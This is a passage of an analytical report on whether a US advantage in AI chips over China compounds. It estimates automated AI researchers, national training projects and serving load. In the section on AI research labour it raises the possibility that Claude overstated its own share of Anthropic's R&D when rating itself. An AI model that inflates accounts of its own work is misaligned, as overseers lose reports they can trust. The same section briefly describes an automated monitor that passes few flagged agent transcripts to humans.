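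A follower can also use the leader's research labour. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories already use American frontier models as tools in their own AI research. These models run on American chips, so they give the laboratories more research labour than their own compute would support. Anthropic wants Washington to help cut off this access. If this effort succeeds, the argument that a compute lead compounds will be stronger.

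The argument also holds only if AI research is automated while the ratio is still high. AI Futures concedes that China will be in a strong position if automation comes only in the 2030s, when China may be making large numbers of its own chips.

### How many researchers a compute stock could run

If an AI system could do everything a human AI researcher does, the number a country could run at once would depend on three quantities:

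researchers running at once = compute stock × share used for them ÷ H100-equivalents per researcher

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, imagined a future company with 10 million H100s, about 70 per cent of the compute the United States held in the spring of 2026. The company's AI systems match the best human researchers, and it uses a fifth of its compute, or two million H100s, to run them. An AI researcher working at human speed needs a fifth of an H100, so the company can run 10 million of them. It could instead run 200,000 at fifty times human speed, each on about ten H100s.

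These are stipulations that Greenblatt chose to explore what full automation would do. He compares the fifth of an H100 per researcher with the human brain, which he estimates does as much computation as between a tenth of an H100 and a whole one. The figure therefore assumes that AI systems will eventually need about as many operations to think as people do.

A rival with a third of the stock would have 3.3 million H100s. On the same assumptions, it could run 3.3 million AI researchers at human speed, or about 67,000 at fifty times human speed. A rival with a tenth of the stock could run one million at human speed, or 20,000 at the faster speed. Greenblatt compares his automated company with an ordinary one that employs 4,000 human researchers and engineers. If each party had a human staff of that size, the leader would have 2,500 AI researchers per human, the rival at three to one about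 830, and the rival at ten to one 250. All three would have vastly more research labour than any laboratory has today.

The rival with a third of the leader's compute could match the leader's 10 million AI researchers by using three-fifths of its compute to run them, instead of one-fifth. It would then have 1.3 million H100s left for experiments, training and customers, while the leader had eight million, so the leader's compute lead for those uses would double from three to one to six to one. The rival with a tenth of the leader's compute could run only five million researchers, even if it used every chip it owned.

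### What changes the number

A developer with twice the compute can run twice as many AI researchers if it gives them the same share of it. That share is harder to settle, because chips that run researchers can't be used for experiments at the same time. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, expects a leading developer at the end of 2027 to use only 6 per cent of its compute to run AI researchers and 35 per cent for their experiments. Dean's estimates for OpenAI in 2024 are 1 and 4 per cent. The researchers' share stays low in the forecast because their labour is already plentiful, while compute for experiments is scarce.

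Using 6 per cent of its compute, Greenblatt's company would run three million AI researchers at human speed. A rival with a third as much compute could match that by using 18 per cent of its own. The lead in the remaining compute would be only slightly larger than before, at 3.4 to one. If Dean is right about the share, a country with a third of the leader's compute can run as many AI researchers with a modest share of its compute, though it would still have far less for their experiments.

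A country that runs its AI researchers faster also gives up more total output than Greenblatt's round numbers suggest. In his example, one researcher at fifty times human speed uses as many chips as fifty researchers at human speed, although he notes that this ignores the efficiency of running them slowly. Dean works out an example for 1,000 specialised chips, which together do as much arithmetic as 100,000 H100s. Each chip has to read the model's five terabytes from memory for every new token, but one reading can serve 440 copies of the model at once. The 1,000 chips can then run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. If the model is instead spread over groups of ten chips, with each group serving only ten copies, the chips run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy is 30 times as fast, but total output falls to about a fifteenth.

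The largest uncertainty is how much compute each AI researcher needs. Milkweed made a rough estimate from software tasks that both people and AI models had attempted for METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Work that took humans 13 hours cost about $80 to run on AI models at developers' prices, or about $6 per hour of human work. Amazon charged about twice that for an hour on an H100, so Milkweed concluded that half an H100-hour could replace an hour of expert labour. At that rate, 10 million H100s would run four million AI researchers if a fifth of the compute went to them.

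Milkweed's figure covers only the tasks that models could already solve, which may well need less compute than the rest. Retail prices are also an imperfect guide to compute because developers choose what to charge. Still, Milkweed's estimate from price lists is within a factor of three of Greenblatt's, which came from a thought experiment. Milkweed used the estimate to show how little compute there was. About four million H100-equivalents were in use at the end of 2024, enough to do the work of eight million people, while the world has roughly a billion knowledge workers. That much compute could supply every AI laboratory with researchers many times over, but it would hardly be noticeable in the wider economy.

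The first AI systems to match top experts may be much more expensive than either estimate implies. Models can often do better on a hard problem by using more compute, and Greenblatt's *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* considers what follows if expert-level work at first requires a great deal of it. He supposes that an AI worker costs ten times as much as a human expert paid $300 an hour, and that a leading developer has $15 million worth of compute to use each hour. That pays for 5,000 AI workers at a time. Because they would work about four times as many hours a week as people do, they would be worth about 20,000 human experts, whereas earlier estimates ran to tens or hundreds of millions.

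Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, has compared the rent of an H100 with a software engineer's pay, and his figures imply a rent of about $2 an hour. At that price, an AI worker that costs $3,000 an hour would need about 1,500 H100s. If Greenblatt's company used a fifth of its 10 million chips this way, it could run only about 1,300 AI researchers, and a rival with a third as many chips could run about 440. Because AI researchers would work longer hours than humans, the leader's would do the work of about 5,300 people and the rival's the work of about 1,800. With 4,000 human researchers on each side, the leader would more than double its research labour, while the rival would add less than half. The conversion is crude because it applies a recent rental price to a guess about future systems, but it shows that the claim of plentiful labour on both sides depends on AI workers being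 cheap.

| Assumptions | Share used | H100-equivalents per researcher | Leader, 10 million | Rival at three to one | Rival at ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's stipulated case | 20% | 0.2 | 10 million | 3.3 million | 1 million |
| Dean's share, Greenblatt's cost | 6% | 0.2 | 3 million | 1 million | 300,000 |
| Greenblatt's share, Milkweed's cost | 20% | 0.5 | 4 million | 1.3 million | 400,000 |
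| Dean's share, Milkweed's cost | 6% | 0.5 | 1.2 million | 400,000 | 120,000 |
| Greenblatt's expensive AI workers | 20% | 1,500 | 1,300 | 440 | 130 |

Greenblatt doubts that AI workers would stay so expensive for long, and suggests that the period could plausibly be three months or less. OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini about 18 months after GPT-4. It was roughly as capable and about 100 times cheaper to run, a twentyfold fall in cost per year. If costs fell fiftyfold in a year because AI systems did much of the research, the equivalent of 20,000 experts would become a million. A three-to-one lead would therefore matter most for research labour in a short initial period, when both sides had too little of it.

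After that period, a leader could still use its extra compute to make its AI researchers better. Greenblatt thinks that by the time expert-level AI labour is abundant, developers may also be able to run a small number of much more capable systems by using far more compute on each task. With three times the compute, a country could run three times as many of these systems, or perhaps make each one more capable. How much more capable depends on how quickly the returns to extra compute fall, which he leaves open.

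### When three to one in chips is not three to one in researchers

The calculations so far assume that both countries have the same model. If the follower's model is older, the follower has less research labour both because it has fewer chips and because each AI researcher takes more compute to run. If the compute needed to run a researcher of a given quality falls twentyfold per year, it falls about 4.5 times in six months. A follower six months behind would then need 4.5 times as much compute for equally good researchers, and a three-to-one lead in chips would become a lead of about 13 to one in research labour. This is probably the best reason to expect a lead to compound, because in this case a lag in capability does widen the gap in usable compute. It also gives the follower a strong reason to steal the leader's finished model, which would immediately bring the ratio back to three to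 one.

The number of AI researchers a country can run also depends on the kind of chips it has. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are better at running AI agents than their rating in H100-equivalents suggests, and they are harder for China to get. If a follower's chips ran half as many agents per H100-equivalent as the leader's, a three-to-one lead in compute would mean a six-to-one lead in AI researchers.

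### AI research labour today

The best current figures on how much AI research is done by AI systems come from Anthropic, which published them in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, which means it could do large parts of a task under close direction. It did none of the measured work entirely by itself. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

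Anthropic used its own model to produce the 26 per cent figure. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. Models may well overstate their own contribution, and Anthropic sells Claude partly on its ability to do such work. Third-party evaluators may be able to check the figure, because Anthropic plans to give them about as much access to its systems and data as it gives employees, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

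Even an accurate figure for AI's share of the work would be hard to turn into an amount of research labour. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, objects that this share doesn't account for how AI changes the work a company chooses to do. If Claude makes it easy to write hundreds of small tests that nobody would have written before, its share of the work goes up, but the research may not move much faster. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is good evidence that delegation is growing quickly inside Anthropic, but it can't be reliably converted into a number of extra researchers.

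Anthropic could probably run many more than 30,000 agents if it had a use for them. At Milkweed's figure of half an H100 per agent, 30,000 agents would need 15,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, enough to rent about 2.3 million H100s for the quarter at $2 an hour each. The agents would use less than 1 per cent of that capacity, or about 13 per cent if each needed ten H100s. Outsiders don't know how much compute an agent uses, and some of the money went on things other than chips. But for now, the number of people who can direct the agents and check their work seems to be a tighter limit than the number of chips.

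There is some direct evidence for this. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Mint reports that one of the company's systems for monitoring its agents flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks and passes only about 50 of them to humans. More chips would let Anthropic run more agents and produce more code, but they would not increase the number of human reviewers.

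Models can already work for a long time without help when a task has a clear result. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could handle software tasks that take people at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. But Anthropic says public benchmarks like METR's can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and it distinguishes the engineering involved (writing code, building infrastructure and overseeing training) from the research.

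Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which is closer to research. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI judged the results by its standards for employees. None of the six met those standards, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of general capability. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two that did best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November.

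These tests are few, and they may understate what models can do in a laboratory where most of the work is code, because Epoch AI studies AI and doesn't build frontier models. They conflict with Anthropic's figures less than they appear to, because a model that does two-thirds of a task well can lead the work while a human supervises and still fail if nobody corrects it.

Chip rental prices also suggest that AI cannot yet replace software engineers. Dwarkesh Patel calculates that if an H100 could run a human-level software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the actual price. One of his readers objects that competition among AI companies would keep the rent well below the value of the work, so a low price does not prove that the work is poor. But a 15-fold gap is still hard to explain if a single chip can already replace an engineer.

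At present, a country with three times the chips does not get three times the research labour, because it needs skilled people to finish and check what the AI agents produce. A rival with fewer chips but plenty of good researchers can make up part of the difference. This could change quickly. Once models can do the work without correction, a laboratory can run as many copies as its chips allow, and a rival with a third of the chips can run a third as many.

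## The view that the largest single project matters more than the national total

No laboratory has access to all of its country's chips. American chips are split among rival developers, cloud companies and recommendation systems, and China's are split in a similar way. A country far behind in total compute might therefore still train a frontier model if it gave enough of its chips to one developer.

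### Enough chips for one laboratory

Barath Harithas makes this argument in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, the CSIS paper that projected a three-fold American lead in chips. He thinks what matters is whether China can gather enough compute for at least one laboratory to match the best American ones. He compares this to nuclear deterrence, where a country needs enough weapons to deter its rival but not as many as the rival has. When he wrote, the largest American training runs used about 100,000 GPUs, at xAI's site in Memphis. He believed China could probably already build a cluster of that size, and might keep up as American clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000 chips and then to a million.

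He also describes a government preparing to direct resources centrally. In 2023 Beijing set up a Central Science and Technology Commission under the Communist Party. Its head, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, also leads the group that approves mergers among chip companies and funds their research.

Harithas does not expect pooling to work indefinitely. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs, and he cites expert estimates that a single frontier model could take millions by 2030. China can put together a large cluster from Huawei's output, smuggled chips and the weaker Nvidia models made for its market, but he doubts that it could obtain millions this way. On this view, export controls that fail to stop China today could still succeed later if the number of chips needed for a frontier model grows faster than the number China can obtain.

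Harithas treats chip counts for the end of 2024 as projections, so he probably wrote the paper late that year. His forecast for American clusters has held up well. Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put the Colossus 2 site, also in Memphis, at 1.11 million H100-equivalents in August 2026. Its Blackwell chips are each worth about 2.5 H100s, so it has roughly 440,000 of them, within the range he expected.

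Harithas's expectation that China would keep pace has fared worse. Huawei's Horinger site passed 100,000 chips only in August 2026, almost two years after the first Memphis cluster. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of Epoch AI's research, puts the site at about 113,000 Ascend chips. Colossus 2 has about four times as many chips and 14 times the computing power. Harithas did warn that China might hide large clusters at aluminium smelters or near big dams, where their power use would attract little notice, and that Americans might learn of Chinese advances a year or two late. China's national stock of chips would still limit the size of any hidden cluster.

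### The break-even point

If a country's concentration is the share of its compute in its largest project, then:

project ratio = national ratio × (leader's concentration ÷ follower's concentration)

To match the leader's largest project, the follower has to pool a share of its own compute equal to the national ratio multiplied by the share of the leader's compute in that project. Suppose the largest American project holds 20 per cent of American compute. If the United States leads China by three to one, China would have to pool 60 per cent of its compute to match that project, which a determined government could do. At ten to one, a project with all of China's compute would have only half as much compute as the American one. China could then reach parity only if the largest American project held 10 per cent or less of American compute.

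| National ratio | Share the follower must pool if the leader's project holds 10% | If it holds 20% | If it holds one-third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to one | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| 5 to one | 50% | 100% | 167% |
| 7 to one | 70% | 140% | 233% |
| 10 to one | 100% | 200% | 333% |

AI Futures uses the same reasoning to explain why the United States has only a modest lead in its scenario. It gives the United States about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. China starts pooling its compute in 2026 and soon has two-thirds of it, or 10 per cent of the world total, in one national project. American compute stays divided among companies, the largest of which has 15 to 20 per cent of the world total. The largest American project therefore has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as China's.

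AI Futures considers these assumptions generous to China, because they include China centralising almost everything within about a year and the United States enforcing its export controls badly. They also put China's share of the world's compute above the roughly 10 per cent in Epoch AI's import data. If China pooled two-thirds of a 10 per cent share, the same American company would have between 2.3 and three times as much compute as the Chinese project.

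### How concentrated each country is

American compute is less concentrated than the fame of a few laboratories suggests. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI alone 10 to 15 per cent. If all of OpenAI's chips were in the United States, it would have had 14 to 21 per cent of American compute. The 20 per cent assumed in the break-even example is therefore realistic, though near the top of this range.

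Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives separate estimates for five American developers. The estimate for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has the narrowest range because it is based largely on SpaceX's own statements about its two Memphis sites. OpenAI's is based on the company's disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power, and a second estimate based on its cloud spending was similar. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are less certain because Google and Meta don't disclose how they divide their chips between frontier AI and the rest of their business. The last column compares each developer with the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates China could use in the spring of 2026.

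| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90 per cent range | Share of China's compute needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 62% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 57% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 43% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 36% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 22% |

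Matching OpenAI would take 62 per cent of China's 2.8 million AI chips. China rents more than a third of them abroad, from many different data centres, and Beijing would find it hard to hand those rented chips to a single project. Without them, the project would need nearly every AI chip inside China.

However, a Chinese project might not need to match everything OpenAI has. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve its users and the other half for research and training. A national project with no customers could match the research half with about 31 per cent of China's 2.8 million. The same adjustment halves every figure in the break-even table. To match the research half of a project that held 20 per cent of American compute, China would need 30 per cent of its own compute at three to one and all of it at ten to one.

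The compute needed to compete is also rising quickly. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) suggests that its capacity will more than triple, to over 5.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on IFP's research, puts China's total at 4.6 million in 2026, including chips it rents abroad, while ChinaTalk's November article implies about six million. OpenAI alone could soon have about as much compute as all of China. This supports Harithas's prediction about the compute needed to compete, and it is happening well before 2030.

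China's compute is spread over many sites and owners. Epoch AI tracks a larger Chinese site than Horinger. Its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a campus elsewhere in Inner Mongolia with 123,000 H100-equivalents, possibly ByteDance's, which may reach 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027. Z.ai has switched on part of a one-gigawatt data centre built with Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*. According to Oladimeji's *DeepSeek Plans 1GW Data Center in Inner Mongolia, China* (2026), DeepSeek plans another of the same size, which should be partly running by early 2028. Chinese chips provide less compute per gigawatt. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, a full gigawatt would supply about 480,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what Colossus 2 already has.

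The size of an American site can also be a poor guide to the size of a project. Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2, so no single developer has all of its 1.11 million H100-equivalents, while OpenAI uses many sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) warns that a facility may run many workloads at once. The 14-to-one ratio between Colossus 2 and Horinger therefore compares sites, and the ratio between projects could be higher or lower.

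The Chinese government has a programme for combining compute, the National Unified Computing Power Network. Harithas calls it China's most ambitious effort at centralisation and likens it to an electricity grid. Its target was 300 exaflops by 2025 (an exaflop is a million trillion operations per second), and he calculates that five American developers would have 30 times as much by the end of 2024. The true gap was smaller, because he counts low-precision operations for the Americans, while Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, gives the Chinese target in 32-bit operations, which are much more demanding.

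The network also probably doesn't concentrate compute in the way Harithas's argument requires. Hanso counted 633 large data centres and 14 national supercomputing centres in China in 2023, a year after the programme began. Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026) describes the programme as a push to build data centres across the country. Such a network can send a customer's job to wherever there are free chips, but one laboratory needs hundreds of thousands of chips for months. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese companies would have to concentrate their compute more than any American laboratory does, which is difficult while they compete so fiercely. ByteDance, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Huawei are all building or planning their own sites, and there is little public sign of the single national project that AI Futures expected to begin in 2026.

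### What pooling costs

Chips in a national training project can't serve ordinary users at the same time. The Sugon 8000 is a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips in Zhengzhou. It could meet 5 to 10 per cent of China's demand for AI text if it did nothing else, according to *GT Economic Investigates*, an article in the state-run Global Times (Li, 2026). Putting ten such clusters into one project would therefore remove enough capacity to meet between half and all of that demand.

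Pooling chips might disrupt other work less if many of China's chips are idle. ChinaTalk estimated that China needed about 431,000 H100-equivalents to serve all its users, with those chips busy 55 per cent of the time, and another 128,000 for training. It reached a national total of 2.8 million by assuming that only a fifth of all Chinese chips were working at any moment. That fifth is a guess based on conversations, with a range of 10 to 30 per cent, and it is hard to reconcile with reports that Chinese developers are desperate for compute. The shortage and the idle chips could both be real if many of those chips are old, scattered or hard to use together.

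Combining different makes of chip is harder. In a training run, thousands of chips calculate adjustments to the same model and have to exchange them at every step, so one slow machine can hold up all the others. Cunningham (2026) explains in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Chinese chips from different companies use different software, number formats and communication systems. A platform can give each make its own task, but there is little public evidence of anyone training a single model on several makes at once.

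Still, a pooled project doesn't have to put all its chips into one training run. Cunningham estimates that the final run may take a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model. A national project could keep one large set of identical chips for that run and use the rest for experiments, tests and fine-tuning. Incompatible chips would make pooling less efficient, but it would still be useful.

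Huawei's chips also lose more of their computing power in training than Nvidia's. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the raw computing power of an Ascend 950DT but gets eight to ten times as much training done, partly because of communication delays and failures in large Ascend clusters. A Chinese project that ran only on Ascends would need 1.6 to two times as many H100-equivalents to do the same training. At a three-to-one ratio, this would raise the break-even point from 60 per cent of China's compute to between 96 and 120 per cent. The Nvidia chips that China has bought or smuggled would reduce this disadvantage.

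However, China can train a strong model without matching the largest American project. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham finds the claim plausible and estimates that the final training run took about 33 days. The model is considerably weaker than the best American ones. He estimates that a developer could train a more capable model, like Kimi K3, with 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips if it had them for much of a year. Based on his comparison with the GB300, 100,000 of these chips would be worth about 50,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 per cent of China's total compute.

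That estimate assumes that K3 used as much training data as LongCat, which K3's developer has not confirmed. Even if the estimate is several times too low, most of the compute at a company like OpenAI must go to things other than a single training run. This is a problem for Harithas's way of measuring the race, because pooling 60 per cent of China's compute would let a Chinese laboratory match the leading American one in experiments and training, whereas a single good model might need only a small fraction of that.

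### Training across distant sites

China could pool its chips without moving them if developers could train one model across several cities. This is difficult because the sites must constantly exchange adjustments to the model, which takes longer over long distances and slower links. Harithas reports that Chinese developers are already training models in more than one data centre, but he thinks that doing it well would require breakthroughs in asynchronous training, in which each site carries on without waiting for the others. This keeps the chips busy, but some work from an outdated copy of the model, so their adjustments may be less useful.

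Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a post on a vendor's blog, is much more optimistic. It reports that in December 2025 China switched on an experimental network linking 40 cities, with a claimed 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre. This is weak evidence about frontier training, because a network can carry data very efficiently in a test and still leave chips waiting when tens of thousands of them have to work in step.

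Other parts of AI development are much easier to spread across sites. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and developers reward its successful answers. According to Cunningham, most of the computation goes into generating the answers, which separate copies of the model can do without communicating much. Experiments on small models can also run wherever there are enough chips. So distant sites could contribute a good deal to a national project even if the main training run stayed in one place.

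### If the United States pools too

Pooling helps China only if the United States doesn't do the same. If both countries put an equal share of their compute into their largest projects, the ratio between those projects equals the national ratio, so a three-to-one national lead would give the American project three times the compute of the Chinese one. In AI Futures' example, an American project with two-thirds of American compute would restore the five-to-one lead.

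The United States could create a much larger single project without a government program or a merger between rivals. Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and had roughly 3.4 million of them in operation, but Google DeepMind used less than half of those. By giving DeepMind the rest, Google could have created a project with more compute than ChinaTalk estimated for all of China a few months later. Google would have had to turn away cloud customers and neglect its advertising business, so it would probably need a very strong reason.

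American developers also pool compute by renting it from one another. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for about $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, more than Horinger and the Ulanqab campus combined. The developers that earn the most money can outbid everyone else for chips, so they can pool compute without an official ordering it.

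Epoch AI expects this concentration to continue for a while, because OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the world as a whole. In a simple illustration, the two companies start with 20 per cent of world compute, and their share doubles in two and a half years if their compute quadruples annually while the world's triples. If OpenAI's share of American compute doubled at that rate from the end of 2025, it would reach 28 to 42 per cent by the middle of 2028. Even at a national ratio of three to one, China would then need 84 to 126 per cent of its total compute to match OpenAI.

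## The view that a compute lead pays off in use rather than in better models

A laboratory can train a good model with a small share of its country's chips, but running that model for millions of users takes many more. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (April 2025), Lennart Heim, who led compute research at RAND, an American think tank, predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. He argued that this would matter less than people feared, because the United States would still have far more chips to put AI to use.

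### One product and many factories

Heim compares chips to production lines. A company with only a few lines can still make a flagship product, but it can't make as many units as a larger rival or try out as many new designs. In the same way, a country short of chips can still carry out a few large training runs, but it will have fewer companies at the frontier, train fewer models at once, serve fewer users and have less to offer customers abroad.

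Estimates for Kimi K3, a strong model that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, support the first half of this argument. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s could in theory finish a training run the size of K3's in about five days, while 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs would need about seven weeks, which is slow but not too long for a determined laboratory to wait.

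To explain how a compute lead pays off in use, Heim imagines AI systems as remote employees. The number a country can employ depends on its compute, so the United States, with roughly ten times as much compute as China, could have ten times as many AI workers in drug discovery, logistics and research. He expects the extra output to compound into a broader economic lead. The chart in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a reprint of the article, shows the United States with 77 per cent of compute and China with 12 per cent, which is closer to six to one.

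### The forecast for 2025

On the most careful comparisons, Chinese models did not catch up with American ones in 2025. At the end of the year, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3. Qwen3-Max was slightly below OpenAI's o3, released in April, although its margin of error was wide. Since 2023 Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a November 2025 evaluation by the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Moonshot's model was the most capable from China at its release but still behind the leading American ones.

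Heim's view looks nearly right on other measures. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 per cent between the two countries' top models in Stanford's AI Index. The choice of tests can greatly change the result. DeepSeek's own figures for its V4 Pro put it on par with American models about two months older. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, which included unpublished tests, put it about eight months behind.

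The gap may have narrowed since then. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that the best Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. But these comparisons cover only models the public can use. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI suspects the gap is widening, because American companies keep some of their best models private.

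Heim was therefore probably wrong about the date, but his argument holds without exact parity, as long as the gap in models is small compared with the gap in chips. A lag of several months is small for a country with perhaps a fifth of its rival's compute. The lag still means America's AI workers would be better as well as more numerous, so its compute lead gives it an advantage in models too.

### How serving uses up chips

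Each request takes up part of a chip's memory and time until the model finishes its answer, so the number of chips a service needs depends on how many requests arrive and how many tokens the model reads and writes for each. In The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China*, Li Boxun of the computing company Infinigence AI describes how the number of tokens per exchange has grown. An exchange with an early chatbot took a few hundred Chinese characters. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, raised this to about 10,000 tokens, and in 2026 the average passed 50,000. Without gains in efficiency, the increase from 10,000 to 50,000 means that a company needs five times as many chips for the same number of exchanges.

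DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors in July 2026 that the company had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham estimates that these could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek's larger model, or 11 to 17 trillion if most of the work went to the smaller one. With the larger model, they could handle 310 to 480 million exchanges a day at 10,000 tokens each, or 62 to 96 million at 50,000. ByteDance's Doubao handled 180 trillion tokens a day in June. At Cunningham's rates, processing that many would take about 170,000 to 930,000 Huawei chips, depending on the size of the model.

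Chips that serve users during the day may be free at night, which reduces the trade-off between serving and research. Developers can use the idle chips for experiments or for the parts of training that consist mostly of having a model generate answers. A large training run is harder to fit around customers because it needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks.

The kind of chip also matters, which is a weakness in Heim's argument. On Cunningham's figures, a GB300 leads an Ascend 950DT by five to one in raw computing power but by only about three to one in serving. If the United States had only GB300s and China only 950DTs, a three-to-one lead in raw computing power would shrink to a little under two to one in serving but grow to five or six to one in training. The lead would then be worth more for making models than for using them. China also has older Nvidia chips, which compare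 much worse with the GB300 at running agents, so its actual mix of chips may not produce this reversal.

### What is left after serving

Suppose two countries have equal models and equally good chips. One has 30 units of compute and the other has 10, and each must first use eight units to serve the same number of users. The leader then has 22 units left for research and state use and the follower has two, so a three-to-one lead in total compute becomes an 11-to-one lead in the compute that remains.

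If R is the ratio of total compute and s is the share of the follower's compute that serving takes, then:

ratio of what is left = (R − s) ÷ (1 − s)

| Share of the follower's compute used for serving | Remainder at three to one | Remainder at ten to one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 to one | 10 to one |
| 25% | 3.7 to one | 13 to one |
| 50% | 5 to one | 19 to one |
| 80% | 11 to one | 46 to one |
| 90% | 21 to one | 91 to one |

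The ratio rises steeply because the same amount of serving takes a much larger share of the smaller stock. But the leader may well choose to serve more people, and if it serves three times as many, it uses 24 units and has six left, which brings the ratio back to three to one. A case in between is probably more realistic. OpenAI used about half of its compute for serving in 2025. If the leader did the same and the follower used 80 per cent, the leader would have 15 units left and the follower two, a ratio of 7.5 to one.

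A government can also make ordinary users wait. If the follower cut its civilian service from eight units to four, it would have six left, and the leader's advantage would fall from 11 to one to 3.7 to one. In peacetime, its companies would lose customers and its economy would slow. In a crisis, it might make the cut at once, so the compute left after civilian service is a better guide to long-term research than to what a state could do in an emergency.

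Chinese developers can also work around limited compute by publishing their models and letting others supply the chips. According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, attributes about a quarter of China's willingness to allow publication to its lack of capacity for serving customers. A model that foreign companies run on their own machines can spread Chinese influence without using Chinese compute. This weakens Heim's point about customers abroad, though the developer gives up some of the income it would need to buy more chips.

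### Signs of scarcity in China

Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, described the problem at a conference in Beijing in January 2026. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) quotes him as saying that Chinese companies were "stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand", which took up the vast majority of their compute. He said OpenAI and others, by contrast, were putting huge amounts into next-generation research, and estimated that American laboratories had ten to 100 times as much compute. If "vast majority" means 80 per cent or more, the Chinese companies he described belong in the lower rows of the table.

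Laboratory heads have reasons to stress a shortage, since it excuses slow progress and strengthens their case for more chips. But most price changes also suggest a shortage. The Business Times reports that Tencent Cloud raised its prices for core models by more than 430 per cent in March 2026, and that ByteDance doubled its price with Doubao 2.1 in June. Zhipu's prices for developers rose 83 per cent in the first quarter, yet its customers made more than four times as many calls. Hardware prices rose too. TechCentral.ie's *Prices of Chinese AI chips soar due to shortage of HBM memory* reports that Huawei raised its quotes for the Ascend 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent within two months.

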